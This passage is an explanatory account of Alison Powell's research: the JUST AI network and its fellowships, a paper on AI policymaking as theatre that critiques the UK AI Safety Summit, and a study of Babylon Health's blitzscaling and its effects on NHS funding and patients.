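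There is less evidence about the rest. All five fellows presented their work at a public panel in June 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures* lists the panel's subjects as public policy, biometric surveillance, data practices and the Dartmouth research, so Fubara-Manuel's interest in visas had presumably extended to biometrics. The original plan included a policy brief of about 10,000 words combining everyone's contributions. According to the institute's profile of Chander, she brought the policy strand together, but the work it features is *Who gets to write the future?*, a piece on anti-racist and creative approaches to policymaking. The same piece appears on Squirrel Nation's profile.

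The fellows also had to spend time on the network itself. They attended regular lab meetings, where Hickman helped them write an agreement on how to do research together. Under the call, they were also expected to write blog posts and take part in a symposium. That was a lot to ask for £10,000, which Ochu and Ward had to share. The institute had planned to end the fellowships in April 2021, but later gave December as the end of the round.

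### Refusal, sustainability and business

JUST AI also ran three working groups, which brought academics together with people from industry and the arts. Hickman and the anthropologist Alexa Hagerty led the group on rights, access and refusal, which asked on what grounds people might refuse a technology. Because human rights, the usual grounds, depend largely on a state willing to enforce them, the group looked for alternatives in feminist theory, disability studies and decolonial thought.

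Disability makes refusal harder to judge, because a device one person wants to avoid may be what lets another take part. Hickman's main example comes from her research on stenographers, who type live captions for deaf students and others. Hickman (2021) explains in *Meet the team* that technology companies like to "scale" access by finding one solution for most users. She developed an approach called Crip AI, which resists automating work such as captioning and values the skill of the people who do it. The name uses a word that many disabled activists have reclaimed. The approach won a British Science Association lecture prize in 2021.

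One objection to Hickman's argument is that skilled captioners are expensive, and many events would have no captions without software. Hickman asks who decides when a cheaper service is good enough, and does not reject technology outright. Her argument is strongest when an institution could afford a captioner but chooses software to save money, and is harder to apply when the only alternative to software is no captions.

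The group on "deep sustainability" looked at the minerals, energy and labour that AI requires, rather than the decisions it produces, which are the usual subject of debates about unfair algorithms. These resources often come from places that see little of the benefit. The group included environmental activists, people from the technology industry and artists such as Samir Bhowmik and the duo Matterlurgy. It planned a reading list and commissioned work, and asked what present users of AI might owe to later generations. Powell had raised environmental justice in her first post about the network, so this group was one of the parts of the project that stayed closest to its original aims.

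A group on ethics in practice examined the commercial pressures that Powell had earlier encountered among start-ups. Its members asked what incentives might encourage better conduct early in a product's development, and whether a company could avoid having to choose between ethics and the market. The project's overviews list these questions but give no answers, and Powell's later summary of JUST AI does not include the group among its three main areas of continuing work.

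### Commissioned science fiction

In summer 2020 the network commissioned several authors to write short stories and matched them with researchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Almost future AI* explains why. A system that predicts from past data treats the future as a continuation of the past, and acting on its predictions can make other outcomes less likely. Fiction can describe those other outcomes in enough detail for people to argue about them.

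Irenosen Okojie, Adam Marek and Tania Hershman tried out ideas for their stories at an online salon on 19 November 2020 and took comments from the public before finishing them. At a second event in March 2021, Hershman read "Bootstrap Heaven" and Marek read "Poppins", followed by a discussion with the philosopher Yasemin J. Erden, according to Birkbeck's *Almost Future AI*. The organisers did not record this event, so that people could talk freely about unfinished work.

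That decision probably improved the evening, but it left little for anyone who was not there. Powell announced a book of the stories for June 2021, then in July moved the date to the end of the year. Her later summary of the project mentions the stories and salons but no book.

### What lasted

Some of the work continued after the fellowships ended, and the parts that lasted best seem to be those that a particular person took with them. Powell's team built a website to document its methods, and Crip AI led to further research and art. Hickman moved to the University of Cambridge in 2021 but kept running the group on rights, access and refusal, according to a biography in InterAccess' *Terra Firma*, an arts project that began in 2023.

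LSE makes a much larger claim in its profile of Powell, that JUST AI "transformed data and AI ethics research in the UK". The project's publications do not establish this. Researchers could test it by repeating the searches from 2021 to see whether research on data justice and AI ethics had moved closer together. Even then, it would still be hard to separate the influence of a team of five from everything else that happened in AI over those years.

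In *A co-produced evaluation of the JUST AI fellowship programme* (2021), a request for proposals, the Ada Lovelace Institute sought an independent evaluator to work with those involved. The study was to cover how the board had chosen the fellows, how well the institute had supported them, and how the programme had affected them and wider research. Work was due to begin in December 2021, but no resulting report appears to be public. The institute's own assessment is a single sentence, now on several of its JUST AI pages, describing the project as a "pilot" that led to a better understanding of the challenges of funding and hosting fellowships, without specifying those challenges.

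The AHRC has since funded a far bigger programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), which the University of Edinburgh leads with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC as partners. BRAID has £15.9 million over six years and has appointed 17 fellows from British universities, each working with an organisation outside the university. JUST AI's much smaller fund, by contrast, was open to people with no academic position. There is no clear evidence that JUST AI led to BRAID, although two of the same institutions are involved and both programmes draw on the arts and humanities.

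## What does Powell argue about AI policy and AI in public services?

In her recent work, Powell turns from the people who build technology to the officials who regulate it and the public services that buy it. She argues that governments often consult experts on AI without giving them much influence, and that a health service can harm itself by adopting the priorities of a technology start-up.

### Consultation as theatre

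Powell wrote *AI policymaking as drama* (Powell and McKelvey, 2024) with Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University. It appeared in *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), a special journal issue on generative AI and the public. Powell and McKelvey had both served as expert witnesses on technology policy for over a decade and had begun to share their experiences of consultations that seemed staged.

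They open with the consultation on Canada's first AI bill. In 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told a parliamentary committee that people had provided input into the bill at more than 300 meetings or consultations. The technology scholar Andrew Clement eventually obtained the list. Most of the meetings were with industry and had taken place after the government released the bill. The list also included one of the two authors, because of what had seemed a friendly conversation after the launch.

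The article uses theatre terms to describe this kind of policymaking. A "stage" is a setting where people discuss policy, such as a televised hearing or a closed meeting, and whoever arranges it influences who gets to speak. The "scene" is the current topic, and researchers whose work doesn't fit it may be left in the wings, outside the discussion.

Powell and McKelvey describe four roles that experts can play. A consultant works for hire, sometimes with industry money. A "good academic" supplies independent evidence, and a "policy operator" is so prominent that governments feel they must consult them. They borrow the fourth role, the "institutional killjoy", from the policy theorist Tess Lea. Killjoys stay involved and insist that officials keep their promises.

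*Ghosts* are past failures and excluded people that nobody on stage acknowledges. For example, Canada tried to use AI and smartphones to trace infections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system needed many people to take part, but years of policy had left some unable to afford mobile service.

McKelvey's own attempt to act as a good academic went badly. At a Canadian hearing in 2016 on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, he presented new measurements to show that a mobile company was giving some applications priority. He had learned of the method only weeks before. The chair let him speak without promising to admit the evidence, the company rejected it, and the discussion returned to the law. The authors take this as a warning that good data may not persuade a regulator. But the chair had some reason for caution, because the other side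 has little time to check late evidence.

The article uses JUST AI as its main British example and mentions no government consultation in which Powell took part. The network's concern with systemic injustice and the environment sometimes felt "out of synch" with the Ada Lovelace Institute's more direct work on policy. AI's environmental impact has since become a policy subject, but the case for refusing AI systems remains marginal. Powell and McKelvey suggest that ideas that arrive too early may haunt later debates.

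They consider whether experts should stay away from the process, or "ghost" it, but also see value in remaining to reject the way officials have framed a problem or to act for the most marginalised people. They conclude that experts should accept feeling ambivalent about taking part, while watching for loud commercial voices that weaken democratic oversight.

Two people's recollections cannot establish how often consultation changes policy. The Canadian list is better evidence than the rest because it has names and dates that others can check. Governments could publish a similar list of whom they met, and when, before citing the meetings in support of a bill, but the article does not pursue this simple remedy.

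### The AI Safety Summit and catastrophic risk

According to the article, British debate moved from ethical principles in the 2010s to technical matters such as auditing, and by 2023 to risk and safety. Powell and McKelvey attribute the shift to risk and safety partly to ChatGPT and partly to a "long-termist" movement led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. The movement had significant funding from the technology industry and promoted the idea that AI could threaten the whole human race.

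The British prime minister convened the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Powell and McKelvey, who were not invited, object to the guest list, which included many industry representatives, a handful of senior politicians and selected academics, but very few of Britain's civil society groups. They write that the format favoured a "cheery, media-friendly narrative" of safety, and that the resulting Bletchley Declaration might have had a negligible effect on British regulation. They see more practical value in the AI Fringe, a parallel series of events on subjects such as work and public accountability. They credit these events with contributing to a trade union bill on AI and employment rights.

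The article says little about catastrophic risk itself. It calls the AI development that worried the long-termists "speculative" and criticises journalists for getting the public to worry about existential risk. It also describes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as former evangelists performing a "second act of regret" that helped the Canadian government promote its bill. These criticisms don't address whether the warnings are correct, since a danger can be real even if industry paid some of the people who described it. Powell does not appear to have published a fuller statement on AI safety.

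### Babylon Health

Babylon Health was a British start-up that offered video appointments and symptom-checking software. *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (Powell, 2026) examines how the company's business practices affected the National Health Service (NHS), which is tax-funded and free to patients. Powell sorted press coverage from 2016 to 2023 by theme and compared the company's promises with official assessments, internal documents and other researchers' case studies.

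Sources date the start of Babylon's work with the NHS differently because they count from different events. Powell's article says the company registered to provide NHS services in 2014. *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?* (Powell, 2026), LSE's write-up of a talk, says it contracted with the NHS in 2015. Babylon launched its online service, GP at Hand, as a paid product in 2016 and turned it into an NHS practice in mid-2017, the relevant year for its effect on other practices. *The Effect of 24/7, Digital-First, NHS Primary Care on Acute Hospital Spending*, by Winward, Patel and colleagues, dates the fully digital service to November 2017.

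Babylon followed a strategy called blitzscaling, which Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made famous. A company using this strategy tries to increase figures that investors can see, such as how many customers and staff it has. It enters new markets quickly and relies on software that costs almost nothing to supply to one more person. Growth attracts investment, which the company spends on growing further. Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, said it had been "spending money like there is no tomorrow".

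Powell objects that each additional patient, unlike an additional app user, takes a clinician's time, which a company trying to reduce waste may want to cut. Babylon's publicity hid this problem behind vague claims about AI. More than half the newspaper articles Powell collected mentioned robots, but employees told *Wired* that the symptom checkers used decision trees that were "not very complex". One designer described a colleague sleeping in the office to finish a demonstration before a BBC interview. Powell had seen much the same pressure among start-ups in VIRT-EU.

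### Who paid for the healthy patients?

General practitioners (GPs) are the doctors NHS patients normally see first. Their practices receive a yearly payment for each registered patient, however often that person needs help. Powell puts this at about £180 in 2021, and the write-up of the talk gives around £120 for an earlier period. Money left over from healthy patients helps pay for those who need a lot of care. To join GP at Hand, patients had to leave their old practice, and the payment went with them.

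Suppose a practice receives £120 for each of 1,000 patients. It spends £60 a year on each of 800 healthy patients and £360 on each of 200 ill ones, so it breaks even. Then 400 of the healthy patients move to an online practice.

| | Old practice before | Old practice after | Online practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Income | £120,000 | £72,000 | £48,000 |
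| Cost of care | £120,000 | £96,000 | £24,000 |
| Balance | £0 | −£24,000 | +£24,000 |

The old practice loses £48,000 in income but saves only £24,000. GP at Hand did attract patients who were likely to be cheap to treat. In *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care*, Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues (2020) discuss an independent evaluation that the NHS commissioned. They report that 94 per cent of GP at Hand's patients were under 45 and only 0.28 per cent were over 70, compared with 12 per cent at an average English practice.

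Powell simplifies the payment by calling it flat. The Carr-Hill formula adjusts most of the money for expected need, using factors such as age. If the practice in the example received £80 for each healthy patient and £280 for each ill one, its loss would fall to £8,000. Some loss might remain, according to an article on a BMJ blog, because adults of the same age differ greatly in their needs. GP at Hand considered some people less suitable for its service, including those with depression or drug problems.

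The neighbouring practices lost their payments, but it is less certain that the online practice gained. GP at Hand's patients had an estimated 4.3 consultations a year, above the national average for their age. *Global sum ‘may not work well’ for GP at Hand model* (Patel, May 2019) reported the evaluators' conclusion that the formula did not account for demand. GP at Hand was still unprofitable in 2022, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health exits last NHS hospital contract as a ‘distraction’*.

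Powell also links GP at Hand to a £22 million shortfall in Hammersmith and Fulham, the London borough where it had its registered address, and describes it as a local government shortfall. The deficit actually belonged to the local NHS commissioning group, as Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported. The group had to pay for all the health care of GP at Hand's patients, including hospital treatment, even if they lived elsewhere. FulhamSW6's *NHS England to Cover Cost of 'GP At Hand' Mobile App* reported that NHS England would provide the £21.6 million. Part of the problem was therefore that money was in the wrong NHS budget, which is separate from the loss to other practices.

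### The symptom-checker dispute

In 2018 Babylon announced that its software had beaten GPs on a major medical exam. Researchers in *The Lancet* found serious weaknesses in the test. Doctors rather than patients had typed in the symptoms, and the test used less than a third of the exam's questions. The software had three attempts at each question, while the doctors had one. Only seven doctors took part, so a small change in how they answered could have altered the result. Babylon's scientists published a rebuttal in 2020.

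David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, tested the chatbot with invented patients. When a man and a woman reported identical chest pain, the chatbot advised the man to go to an emergency department, but gave the woman information about panic attacks and suggested that she see a GP. Watkins also entered a painful breast lump for a 66-year-old woman. The chatbot asked whether she was pregnant or breastfeeding, then listed osteoporosis among the likely causes without suggesting breast cancer.

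Watkins repeated these criticisms on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in February 2020, where Babylon's former head of regulatory affairs, a doctor, said that nobody had assessed how well the app worked. The company described its checker as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category, while the press wrote about a robot doctor. The medicines regulator updated its guidance only in 2020, when the software was already in use, and announced that Babylon's devices would change class. Powell argues that the company's vagueness about its products helped it avoid stricter rules. She adds that the same gap in regulation may be opening again now that people use ChatGPT.

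### Epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice means wronging people by discounting what they know or their standing to know it. The software's error about chest pain was not itself an injustice of this kind, but it would lead to one if the woman told a nurse that the pain felt nothing like panic and the nurse trusted the app over her because it seemed more objective. Powell thinks clinicians can lose authority in a similar way when managers treat diagnosis as a mechanical process and stop valuing what doctors learn from knowing their patients.

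The clearest example in the study is Watkins, who had relevant expertise and was accused of trolling the company. Powell does not describe any patient whom a clinician disbelieved because of Babylon's software, so for patients she has identified a plausible risk more than a documented harm.

### Wolverhampton and bankruptcy

Babylon's most ambitious NHS contract was in Wolverhampton, a city of about 300,000 people. The ten-year partnership was announced in January 2020 (Digital Health, *Two midlands NHS trusts end partnerships with Babylon*, 2022). The company promised an app that would connect GP and hospital care, monitor people's health and hold their records. Powell says 5,000 people signed up, while BusinessCloud gives about 7,000. Either figure is roughly 2 per cent of the 300,000 reported in headlines.

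In August 2022 the hospital trust's board minutes recorded that Babylon wanted to end the partnership in primary care, according to Pulse. By then the company was pursuing business with American insurers. Powell writes that Babylon "may well have" used British health data from Wolverhampton to train products for other markets, but she offers no direct evidence.

The American expansion also failed, because Babylon was spending faster than it could raise money. Powell dates the bankruptcy to 5 September 2023. Babylon sold GP at Hand to eMed. A profitable Babylon would have drawn healthy patients away from other practices just as effectively, so the collapse does not prove that the NHS suffered.

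### Access, convenience and newer AI

Powell gives little attention to the fact that many patients liked GP at Hand. In the evaluators' survey, 71 per cent of respondents rated its care above that of their previous practice and 11 per cent rated it below. Some told interviewers that without the service they would have to miss work to see a doctor. Only about 6 per cent of the patients contacted completed the survey, so the true figures may be less favourable. Still, Powell recommends putting the quality of relationships before speed, but most of these patients had deliberately chosen speed over seeing the same doctor.

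Powell says that GP at Hand's patients used urgent care and hospitals more than expected, but Salisbury and colleagues report that the patients had below-average hospital admissions and outpatient visits both before and after joining. Emergency visits appeared to fall, although the evaluators could not be confident about the reason. GPs who worked for the service seemed very satisfied in 2019, which does not fit easily with Powell's account of precarious work, though conditions may have changed later.

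Winward and colleagues, who all worked for Babylon, found that hospital spending on its patients in 2019–20 was 15 to 51 per cent below the regional average, depending on how they adjusted for need. Babylon could cite this as evidence that quick access saves money, but the finding would support Powell's complaint about payments if the patients were healthier than the formulas assumed.

One company's failure is too little evidence to judge how such partnerships usually turn out. Livi and Push Doctor supplied video consultations through existing GP practices, so patients kept their usual doctors and the practices did not lose payments. The cost shift therefore depended on NHS registration and funding rules as well as on Babylon's strategy. NHS For Sale, a campaign site, reports that changes to those rules reduced Babylon's income from April 2019.

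*Anatomy of Success* (2026), from the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, recommends stronger support for the best innovators to work with the NHS at scale, but calls public wariness of technology firms' claims understandable. Powell would first judge a company's promises against the NHS Constitution, which sets out the service's principles. That test is sensible, but it won't always count against efficiency, because the constitution also calls for the best value for taxpayers' money.

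Babylon's decision trees are a poor guide to how well current AI diagnoses illness, and the examples of bad advice will matter less as software improves. But much of Powell's case does not depend on accuracy. Even with a perfect chatbot, GP at Hand could have attracted young, healthy people and left neighbouring practices with patients who cost more to treat. The NHS would still have had to decide who should profit from its data, and Babylon could still have abandoned Wolverhampton. Better software might make epistemic injustice worse for the few patients it got wrong, since staff would have more reason to trust it. Powell's claim that digital services add to doctors' work depends more on accuracy, because it would fail if AI could safely replace consultations.

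### Current research

The Babylon study is part of Powell's current project, Deceptive Stories of Technology (and what to do about them). LSE describes the project as an inquiry into who tells stories about technology, whose interests designers build into that technology, and whether public organisations could act on different stories. Powell presented the research at LSE on 28 October 2025. LSE's *Developing technology for the public interest* (2025) advertised the talk as a "cautionary tale". LSE published its write-up on 27 January 2026.

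The project also covers low-traffic neighbourhoods, where councils restrict through traffic on residential streets. Powell is studying how data-based consultations can alienate the public and add to political polarisation. She is also developing principles for fairer technology, including reciprocity and repairability, which she hopes to test with communities and public bodies.
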